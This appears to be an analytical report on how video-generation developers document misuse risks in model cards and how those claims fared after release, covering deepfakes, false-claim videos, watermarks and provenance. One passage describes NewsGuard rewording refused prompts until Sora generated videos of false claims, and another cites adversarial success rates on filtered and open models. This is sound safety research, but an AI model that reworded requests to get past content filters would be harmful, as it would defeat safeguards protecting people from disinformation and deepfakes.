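| Veo 3's weakness, according to Google | What Google says about Gemini Omni |
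|---|---|
| Poor at generating text | Advertised for animated text, though "perfectly accurate text" remains a challenge |
| Favours cinematic footage with frequent cuts | Example prompts ask for one continuous shot |
| Deepfakes are hard to control, especially speech | A character from a picture can copy the movement and dialogue in a user's video |
| Small errors make videos look fake | More realistic movement, though complex motion remains a challenge |

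These are partly advertising claims, and the model may do less well in practice. The most important change is probably editing. In *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google invites users to ask the model to change what happens in a video they shot themselves. An abuser who starts with shaky phone footage doesn't need the model to imitate that style, so Veo 3's bias toward cinematic footage would no longer offer much protection.

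Google DeepMind has published little about whether its conclusions still hold. Its *Veo 3.1 Lite* (2026) refers readers to the Veo 3 card for the safety approach and adds only that tests showed no "safety regression" compared with Veo 3.1. The company's index has no separate card for the full Veo 3.1, so readers don't know what level of safety the Lite model matched. The company was more precise about quality, reporting that the Lite model had a win rate of 54.6% against Veo 3.1 Fast on 1,000 written prompts.

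The May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash lists types of testing but reports no findings on dangerous capabilities or deepfakes. The PDF version, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026), links to a frontier safety report, but that report covers Gemini 3 Pro. Later cards in the company's index, including updates for Veo 3 and Omni Flash, could contain a newer assessment.

The May card does disclose one specific danger, which is that Omni Flash can change what people say in a video. Google DeepMind writes that it is restricting this ability while it works out how to offer it safely. At launch, users could create an avatar that looked and sounded like themselves. Customers could check the restriction by trying to edit someone's speech, but Google DeepMind doesn't say what its tests found or what would have to change before it releases speech editing.

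### Why persuasion disappeared from OpenAI's assessment

OpenAI's first Sora card has a section on the Preparedness Framework, the company's procedure for assessing severe risks from its models. In December 2024, the framework covered persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence of significant risk from Sora in any of these categories except persuasion. It argued that the others mostly concern models that work with computer systems or scientific knowledge, or that make their own decisions.

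This argument should remain valid longer than Google's, because better image quality doesn't enable a model to attack a computer. It weakens when a developer combines a video generator with a general reasoning model, as Google says it has done in Gemini Omni.

OpenAI thought Sora could pose a persuasion risk through impersonation, misinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving away money or information). Its risk framework at the time had levels from low to critical, but OpenAI didn't assign Sora one. It described its safeguards instead, including blocks on videos of well-known public figures.

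The Sora 2 card has no Preparedness section. Five months before publishing the card, OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The revised framework tracks only biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

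OpenAI says persuasion doesn't meet these criteria but doesn't say which ones it fails. It most likely fails on severity. If scammers used fake videos to steal $10,000 from each of a million people, the damage would be $10 billion, far below the threshold. Persuasion more plausibly meets the "net new" criterion. People could already fake videos in 2021, OpenAI's baseline year, but the framework also counts a harm as new if AI makes it possible at a much lower cost or on a larger scale.

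In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it will handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations into misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as common standards for labelling AI content.

In his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI hadn't even kept persuasion as a research category, the framework's label for risks that need more study before the company can track them. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), offered a milder reading, suggesting that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

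The Sora 2 card lacks a Preparedness section because the revised framework covers only releases that might plausibly reach one of its thresholds. That doesn't explain why OpenAI published no other assessment of how convincing Sora 2's fakes were. The card's filter score for political persuasion measures how often OpenAI blocked such videos, not how persuasive they were.

OpenAI instead listed restrictions in the Sora 2 card. At launch, users couldn't generate public figures from a written prompt or alter an existing video, and real people could appear only if they had consented through the app's cameo feature. These rules were more useful to outsiders than Google's phrase "quite good", because anyone with access could test them. But they covered only OpenAI's product at launch and didn't show what the model could do without them.

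OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with EU and Californian rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation", including election interference, as a systemic risk. It defines three tiers of capability for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing beforehand.

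The harm a clip does can depend on where people post it. OpenAI's first Sora card gives the example of a protest scene, which is harmless in a film but becomes disinformation when someone posts it as news. Tests before release can't predict where people will post a clip, but they can measure how closely a fake resembles a real person and how often viewers believe it. If OpenAI relies on monitoring, outsiders can judge the risk only if it publishes what the monitoring finds.

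### What other developers publish

The introduction to ByteDance's technical paper on Seedance 2.0 includes a paragraph on safety. The company says there that it has a "structured safety assessment framework" and works continuously to reduce risks, but doesn't name any tests or give any results.

News reports are more informative. In February 2026, Wu (2026) reported that ByteDance had suspended a Seedance 2.0 feature that created a voice from a photo of someone's face. According to Sixth Tone, ByteDance's Jimeng app also began to block uploads of celebrities' faces and to check users' identity before they could generate their own likeness. The Next Web (2026) reported that ByteDance worked with an outside red-teaming partner before the international release and blocked uploads that show real faces.

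ByteDance therefore did more testing than readers would guess from the paragraph in its paper. This is a good reason to distinguish between a company that hasn't tested for misuse, one that has tested but published nothing, and one that has published results that are hard to find.

xAI's video generator, Grok Imagine, shows why the distinction matters. A record in an incident database, OECD's *xAI's Grok Imagine Sparks Controversy with Adult Content Generation Feature* (2025), describes sexual videos and celebrity deepfakes soon after launch and safeguards that appeared insufficient. (An AI system wrote the record's summary.) eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026) reports on the version released the following February. A web search turns up no safety document from xAI for that version, but one could exist under another name or inside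 a document on a different Grok model. Even if xAI has published nothing, it may have run tests.

It is unclear whether Kuaishou, Alibaba, Tencent, Sand.ai, Runway and Midjourney have published misuse tests. Alibaba's and Tencent's technical reports are mainly about design and training, the launch posts from Sand.ai and Runway promote new models, and Midjourney's two legal filings cover questions about data. A company would be more likely to put misuse tests in a separate safety document, so their absence from these documents would be weak evidence that it hadn't done any.

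### When anyone can download the model

An assessment of a closed service can take its filters into account, because customers can't switch them off. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the developer's filters, so a filter with 98% recall on the developer's own website wouldn't limit what that person can generate. If the developer later discovers a problem, it also can't block that person's account or withdraw the downloaded copy.

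For these models, the important question is what the network can do without filters. Excluding harmful videos from the training data can help, since that affects the weights themselves. But users can also fine-tune the model by training it further on their own material. A few clips of one person might improve its imitation of that person, and ordinary phone footage might correct a bias towards cinematic shots.

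OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says capability tests should approximate what an adversary could get out of the model, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if the company plans to release the weights. The same standard would suit HunyuanVideo, Wan and MAGI-2. Google's argument that Veo 3 makes poor deepfakes would still apply if the filters were removed, but not if someone fine-tuned the model to make better ones.

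*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found that adversarial requests produced the intended harmful output 34% of the time on the Seedance 2.0 service, which has filters, and 73% to 92% of the time on three open models. The models differ in other ways too, so filters may account for only part of the gap.

### Why the cards rely on provenance

A filter screens a video before anyone posts it, so it can't detect whether the person who made a protest scene will present it as fiction or as news. Provenance signals can help later, when a viewer wants to check whether the scene is real. OpenAI gives this reason in both Sora cards, and Google writes in the Veo 3 card that SynthID can mitigate the deepfake risk "in part".

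The signals differ in who can check them and what they show:

| Signal | Who can check it | What it shows if present | Why an AI video may lack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Any viewer | Someone labelled the clip as AI-made | Someone cropped it out, or the service allowed downloads without it |
| C2PA metadata | Anyone with a suitable reader | Which company signed the file and what it recorded about the file's origin | A website or screen recording dropped it |
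| SynthID | Anyone with access to Google's checking tools | A system that uses SynthID made or edited the clip | Another system made the clip, or later editing damaged the mark |
| OpenAI's internal detection tools | OpenAI staff | The clip probably came from OpenAI's products | The tools missed it, or another company's model made it |

None of these signals shows whether the events in a video happened. Google adds SynthID to videos that users edit with Omni as well as to those they generate from scratch. A real recording of a politician, edited only to change the wall colour, could therefore carry the same mark as a generated video of a speech the politician never gave. OpenAI's promises for Sora 2 covered its own website and app, but the card made no such promise for videos that other companies would generate through its planned API.

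To rely on a signal, people need to know how often it survives compression, cropping and screen recording, and how often the detector flags an unmarked video by mistake. The two Sora cards, the May 2025 Veo 3 card and the May 2026 Omni Flash card give neither rate. In the first Sora card, OpenAI says its internal search tool helps staff identify Sora videos "with high confidence", but doesn't quantify that confidence. Google doesn't specify what share it means by "in part".

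An invented example shows why the rates matter. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 clips on a website are AI-made, a third of those come from tools that add SynthID, and the mark survives 80% of the time. A detector would find about 27 of them. Of the other 973 clips, 73 would be AI-made. A clip without a detectable mark is only slightly less likely to be AI-made than a random clip (7.5% versus 10%). Even if every mark survived, the share would fall only to 6.9%, because most of the AI videos never had a mark.

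The false-alarm rate determines how far people can trust a positive result. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the other 973 clips, it would add about ten false flags to the 27 correct ones, so more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, nearly every flag would be correct.

Even a perfect label would prevent only some of the harm from deepfakes. It could stop a viewer from believing a fake speech or sending money to an impostor. But a sexual video depicting someone without their consent can humiliate them even when everyone knows it is fake, so developers have to prevent such videos from being generated instead of relying on labels.

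## Do the documents hold up after release?

When Google launched Gemini Omni Flash on 19 May 2026, the model card left out the test results that such cards normally include. Google DeepMind wrote that it would share its evaluations once developers and business customers could use the model. It listed five tasks: generating video with sound from text, from a starting image or from reference material, editing video, and generating images. Subscribers could already use the model in the Gemini app and in Flow, Google's film-making tool. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash* noted that Google hadn't disclosed which benchmarks it had used to compare Omni with Veo 3 or with rivals.

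### Do model cards keep pace with the models?

Google opened the model to developers six weeks later. Gerstenhaber (2026) announced the release in *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market* and sent readers to the Gemini Omni product page for benchmarks, not to the card. In the text of that page, Google claims "exceptional results" in four of the five tasks and leaves out image generation.

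*Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports some of the results. Human raters ranked Omni Flash first for overall preference and for following instructions, both on 504 editing examples and on the 1,003 MovieGenBench prompts that Google had used for Veo 3. On 355 pairs of images and prompts from VBench, it tied for first with Kling and Grok Imagine. The article gives rankings without win rates, so readers still can't tell by how much Omni Flash won.

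Google therefore kept much of its promise, but apparently outside the card. A card has a date and describes a particular model, but companies rewrite product pages when they release something new. The Gemini Omni page now advertises features that arrived with Omni 1.1 Flash in August, such as cheap 360p drafts, but still attributes the "exceptional results" to Omni Flash. Readers can't tell from this text which version the raters saw.

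Google DeepMind updated the Omni Flash card on 27 August. Agentpedia, a guide for software developers, reports that the new version also covers Omni 1.1 Flash and still describes the models' abilities in words, without scores. The guide is weak evidence, because it also says there are no public benchmarks, even though Google had released its rankings two months earlier. It could have missed results in the card too.

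There is even less evidence about the November card for Omni 1.2 Flash. Oberoi (2026), in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, repeats Google's promises of better visual consistency and more natural speech but mentions no test results. TrustList, a software directory, found no independent test of the model. It remains unconfirmed whether either card contains the evaluations that Google postponed in May.

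The model's abilities changed in the meantime. In August, Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* announced a way to continue a video in ten-second steps, up to 40 seconds in total. Several of the example prompts give a person in the video new lines to speak. In May, Google DeepMind had restricted changes to people's speech because it was still working out how to offer them safely. The code sample in the August post continues a clip the model itself made, which is much less dangerous than adding words to real footage of a politician. But the post doesn't specify whether the feature also works on uploaded videos of real people, and it includes no safety results.

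Google also retires old versions quickly. According to TrustList, Google has sent all requests for Omni 1.1 Flash to Omni 1.2 Flash since 3 December 2026. TrustList gives a maximum of 30 seconds for extended scenes in Omni 1.2, so a company that built an app around 40-second scenes may have lost a quarter of the length without changing anything. Google does the same with some of its language models. According to its developer changelog for 8 October, requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

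Rerouting also limits what outsiders can check. When Omni Flash cost 10 cents per second of video, anyone could have generated a ten-second clip for each of the 1,003 MovieGenBench prompts for about $1,000, not counting payments to raters. Once Google reroutes a model's requests to a new model, nobody outside the company can repeat a test of the old one, and a fault in the new model's clips is weak evidence of whether the old model's card was accurate.

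The Veo 3.1 Lite card has a different problem, because most of its content is in another document. Google DeepMind refers readers to the Veo 3 card ten times, on subjects including architecture, training data, hardware, limitations and safety. The Lite card's only evidence on quality is two win rates against Veo 3.1 Fast, 54.6% on written prompts and 47.2% on 646 prompts with a starting image. The second figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the two models may be equally good at that task.

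Reusing a description saves work and is reasonable if the models share a design and training data. Reusing a list of limitations is less reasonable, since a smaller model may fail more often or in other ways. The Veo 3 card says that complex motion "remains a challenge", but Lite's customers can't tell whether their model handles it worse. Google DeepMind also updated the Veo 3 card in January 2026, and another update would change what the Lite card tells its readers.

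Readers get little help in finding out what changed between versions. Google DeepMind's index shows one date per model, with no list of changes and no links to earlier versions. The May text of the Omni Flash card is still online as a PDF, so a reader who saved the URL can compare it with a later version.

OpenAI's record is mixed. The original PDF of the Sora 2 card is still available, as is the web version, OpenAI's *Sora 2*. But OpenAI must have edited its launch post after publication, because the post has a section on "characters", a feature that OpenAI called "cameo" at the app's launch. Readers therefore can't assume that the rest of the post describes the safeguards of September 2025.

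### What happened after Sora 2 launched

OpenAI named two new risks in the introduction to the Sora 2 card: "nonconsensual use of likeness or misleading generations". NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested for the second risk two weeks after launch.

Its analysts took recent claims from a database of provably false stories. They left out six that centred on named public officials, since OpenAI's rules already blocked public figures, and kept the 20 most recent of the rest. They typed each claim into Sora as a plain statement and, if Sora refused, tried up to two other wordings. Sora made videos for 11 claims at the first attempt and for five more after rewording, hence the published rate of 80%. The videos showed, for example, a Moldovan election official destroying ballots and immigration officers detaining a toddler. Five of the 20 claims came from Russian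 influence operations, and Sora made videos for all five.

The test used only 20 claims, so the true rate for claims of this kind could be from about 58% to 92%. The rate would also be lower for a sample that included public officials. If Sora had refused all six excluded claims, it would have made videos for 16 of 26, or 62%. The test doesn't measure how often ordinary users ask for such videos. NewsGuard also licenses its data to technology companies, so it benefits when people worry about misinformation. But it described its method clearly enough for others to repeat the test while Sora was available.

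Most of NewsGuard's videos probably fell outside the category of political persuasion, in which OpenAI reported that its output filters blocked 95.52% of violating videos. At that rate, the filters would have let through about one of 20 violating videos, not 16. One of NewsGuard's videos showed a Coca-Cola spokesperson announcing that the company would stop sponsoring the Super Bowl. This is false, because Coca-Cola isn't a sponsor, but it isn't political persuasion in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's table has no row for false claims in general, so its readers could not have predicted NewsGuard's result.

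Other failures occurred in categories that OpenAI had scored. *The Repost #07* (2025), a newsletter from Australia's RMIT University, summarises several. Misinformation researchers told the Guardian that they could generate videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, and a civil rights group documented racist, homophobic and misogynistic clips.

These reports don't show that the scores for violence and hate were wrong, because even a filter with high recall misses many videos when an app is popular. People downloaded Sora a million times in its first five days, according to NewsGuard. The only way to test the published rates was to count the violating videos the filters caught and missed, which only OpenAI could do.

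OpenAI was less prepared for videos of dead celebrities. According to the card, users couldn't generate public figures from a written prompt. A reader would have expected this rule to cover Martin Luther King Jr., but in practice OpenAI applied it to living people and allowed historical figures. Users soon made clips of King, Michael Jackson and the actor Robin Williams. Williams's daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her the clips of her father. On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of King after what they called disrespectful depictions. OpenAI also began to let representatives of recently deceased people ask it to block those people's likenesses.

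The Sora 2 card mentioned neither OpenAI's original policy on copyrighted characters nor the one that replaced it less than a week later. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 September, before the launch, that OpenAI had told studios and talent agencies that Sora would use copyrighted material unless the owners opted out. Within days of the launch, users had filled the app with characters such as Pikachu and SpongeBob SquarePants. On 3 October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised owners more control over their characters, similar to the opt-in rule for real people's likenesses. In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora.

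### What happened to Sora's labels

OpenAI relied on visible watermarks and C2PA metadata to tell viewers that a Sora video was AI-made. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video that carried the metadata to eight large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and they had to click on the description to see the notice.

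This test result is consistent with OpenAI's promise to attach the metadata. But it shows that the metadata helped viewers much less than readers of the card might have expected, even though several of the platforms' owners publicly supported the C2PA standard. OpenAI could have run the same test before launch with one video and eight accounts and reported the result in the card.

A visible watermark doesn't depend on a platform's cooperation, but viewers have to notice it and know what it means. NewsGuard found three viral Sora videos cited as evidence that police had pepper-sprayed left-wing protesters. The clips still had the Sora watermark, but many viewers seemed to believe them anyway. NewsGuard also reported that the mark could be removed, and OpenAI's spokesperson didn't answer its question about this.

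Viewers who ask a chatbot whether a video is real usually get the wrong answer. For a test covered in The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, NewsGuard made 20 Sora videos of false claims and showed them to three chatbots. OECD's *AI Chatbots Fail to Detect AI-Generated Videos, Enabling Misinformation Spread* (2026) specifies that the error rates are for videos without watermarks. Grok failed to identify 95% as AI-made, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. (A rate of 92.5% isn't possible with 20 answers, so the analysts must have asked about each video more than once.)

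The ChatGPT result is awkward for OpenAI because the company told NewsGuard that its internal search tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". If so, OpenAI could have recognised most of these clips, but people who asked ChatGPT about them got no benefit from those tools.

### Seedance 2.0 and the film studios

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026, and a generated clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on a rooftop went viral. The Motion Picture Association, which represents large American studios, accused the service of using copyrighted works on a massive scale in a single day. Disney and Paramount each sent ByteDance a letter demanding that it stop, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the model. On 16 February, ByteDance said it would strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised use of intellectual property and likenesses. It had already suspended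 the feature that created a voice from a photograph of a face.

In March, ByteDance delayed the wider international release of Seedance 2.0. It then added the model to its video editor, CapCut, first in a few countries that included Brazil and Indonesia but not the United States. ByteDance said CapCut would block videos made from uploads of real faces, block unauthorised use of copyrighted characters, and add an invisible watermark.

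ByteDance's technical paper appeared in April, two months after the first complaints. By then the company knew which risks had caused trouble and what it had changed in response, but the paper's single paragraph on safety doesn't give a figure for how often the new filters block a famous character or a real face. This omission is worse than OpenAI's, because OpenAI published its card on launch day and could only guess what users would do.

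### Press tests of Veo 3

In June 2025, a few weeks after Google launched Veo 3, TIME magazine tested the model and was able to generate realistic videos of a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple and of an election worker shredding ballots.

TIME's videos contained mistakes, as Google's report would lead readers to expect. Google had treated visible errors as a protection, but experts told TIME that such clips could still fuel unrest if someone posted them with a misleading caption during breaking news. They doubted that people would notice the errors in that situation. TIME didn't publish a success rate, so its test shows what the model could do but not how reliably.

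At launch, Google relied mainly on SynthID, an invisible watermark, to label Veo 3's videos. After TIME contacted the company, it said it would add a visible watermark. Google could have predicted without testing that an invisible mark wouldn't warn someone scrolling through a feed.

In July 2025, the monitoring group Media Matters found racist AI-generated videos on TikTok, many of which depicted Black people through old stereotypes. One had more than 14 million views. The group linked the clips to Veo 3 because many had a "Veo" watermark and lasted no more than eight seconds, the model's maximum. The watermark is good evidence for that link, but clips without it could have come from another generator.

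The watermark helped researchers trace these clips but did little to reduce the harm, since a racist joke doesn't depend on viewers believing the scene is real. Google had studied how Veo 3 depicts race when users don't mention it, but readers couldn't tell from the published findings how the model would respond to people who wanted racist videos.

### Which problems did the documents anticipate?

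The table compares what each developer had published about a risk with what happened after release. A risk counts as measured only if the developer published a number for it.

| Model and risk | In the developer's document | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Sora 2: violence and hate | Named and measured | Researchers generated violent scenes; hateful clips spread |
| Sora 2: false claims | Named, not measured | Videos for 16 of 20 false claims |
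| Sora 2: dead public figures | Not named | OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. |
| Sora 2: copyrighted characters | Not named | OpenAI changed its policy within days |
| Sora 2: platforms ignore labels | C2PA metadata promised; effect on other platforms not measured | One of eight platforms told viewers |
| Veo 3: misleading news footage | Named, not measured | TIME obtained realistic fakes; Google added a visible watermark |
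| Veo 3: deliberately racist clips | Covered at most by general statements on policy violations | One clip had over 14 million views |
| Seedance 2.0: characters and actors | General paragraph on safety, published afterwards | Studios complained; ByteDance added restrictions |

Journalists and campaigners test the risks they already worry about, and a risk that never caused trouble wouldn't appear in the table, so the table can't show how often developers' assessments turn out to be right. For instance, Google predicted in its assessment that there would be no serious incidents involving Veo 3 and robotics or cyberattacks, and nobody seems to have reported any.

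In the two rows where the developer named a risk without measuring it, the warning was correct, but readers couldn't tell from it how bad the problem would be. "Misleading generations" would have been accurate whether Sora had made videos for one of NewsGuard's 20 claims or all of them. Measuring the risk wouldn't have taken much work. NewsGuard needed two analysts and 20 prompts, and OpenAI already had thousands of adversarial prompts and an automated system for testing its filters.

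The Sora 2 card omits copyright, the most predictable of these problems. OpenAI had already discussed the subject with studios, so it can't have overlooked the risk. It more likely left copyright out because lawyers suing the company could cite a published figure for how often Sora imitated famous characters. If so, system cards are probably least informative about the risks that expose a developer to lawsuits, and the omission of such a risk doesn't mean it is small.

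### Did Sora's safeguards improve with use?

Developers can reasonably reply to these comparisons that a card describes a product on the day it launches, and that some problems appear only when millions of people start using it. OpenAI made this point in the Sora 2 card, where it described an "iterative approach to safety" and promised to learn from how people used the product. It started by inviting a limited number of users and restricting uploads.

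Some safeguards did get stricter. On 10 October 2025, NewsGuard's analysts obtained Sora videos resembling Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky from a prompt that didn't name him. Sora refused when they tried again on several accounts five and six days later. OpenAI may have tightened the filter, or the filter may have been inconsistent. The changes on King and copyrighted characters were clearer improvements for the people who had complained.

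But outside pressure seems to have driven many of these improvements. OpenAI acted on videos of King after his estate objected, Google added its watermark after a magazine contacted it, and ByteDance promised stronger safeguards after studios sent letters. This is a form of learning from use, but it works best for people with lawyers or access to the press, and much less well for a private person who appears in a humiliating fake.

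OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* is a good test of the reply because it describes the safeguards after almost six months of use. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* dates the post to 23 March 2026.

| Safeguard | At launch, September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of real people | Restricted | Allowed if the user declares that the people agreed |
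| Filters on videos made from such photographs | Not needed while uploads were restricted | Stricter than for the consent-based characters feature |
| Visible watermark | On "all outputs" | Moving watermark with the creator's name on "many outputs" |
| C2PA metadata | On all videos | On all videos |
| Published filter scores | Twelve | The same twelve |

The characters feature required the person depicted to record themselves, whereas a declaration of consent depends on the user's honesty. After OpenAI loosened the rule on photographs, protection therefore depended heavily on the new filters, and OpenAI published no scores for them.

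OpenAI's claims about watermarks also became harder to check. Its launch post said that "all outputs" carried a visible watermark, so a single clip without one would have disproved the claim. The March post still says that every video has visible and invisible signals, according to Digital Watch, but OpenAI promises the moving watermark only for "many outputs" and for videos made from photographs of real people. A viewer who sees a clip without the moving watermark can't tell whether something went wrong or OpenAI never added one.

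OpenAI wrote in the card that it would refine Sora "to balance safety while maximizing creative potential", which allows for looser rules as well as stricter ones, so changing safeguards is consistent with the card. The reply is weaker when it suggests that readers shouldn't expect a launch document to describe the later product. OpenAI had turned its red-team prompts into an automated test, so it could have run the test again in March and published the new scores beside the old ones to show whether six months of use had made the filters better.

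### What remains of Sora

On 24 March 2026, one day after the safety post, OpenAI announced it would close Sora. The app and website shut down on 26 April, and the company scheduled the programming interface, which let other businesses generate videos with Sora 2, to close on 24 September. Press reports attributed the decision to the high cost of generating video and a shift towards coding and business products, not to the incidents. Disney's plan to license its characters also ended.

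OpenAI's card for the first Sora, the Sora 2 card and both posts on Sora 2's safeguards are still public. Historians and regulators can use them to establish what OpenAI said about its tests, but the cards are less useful as warnings to customers now that Sora has none. Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat NewsGuard's test or measure how well the March filters worked.

Sora videos are still in circulation, and some of the risks remain. People can check a saved clip for C2PA metadata if no website has removed it. If the metadata is gone, the best remaining evidence may be in OpenAI's internal search tools. OpenAI said publicly in 2025 that it maintained these tools, but it didn't commit to keeping them after Sora closed. A journalist who finds an unmarked Sora clip during the next election may have to ask OpenAI whether it can still identify the clip.
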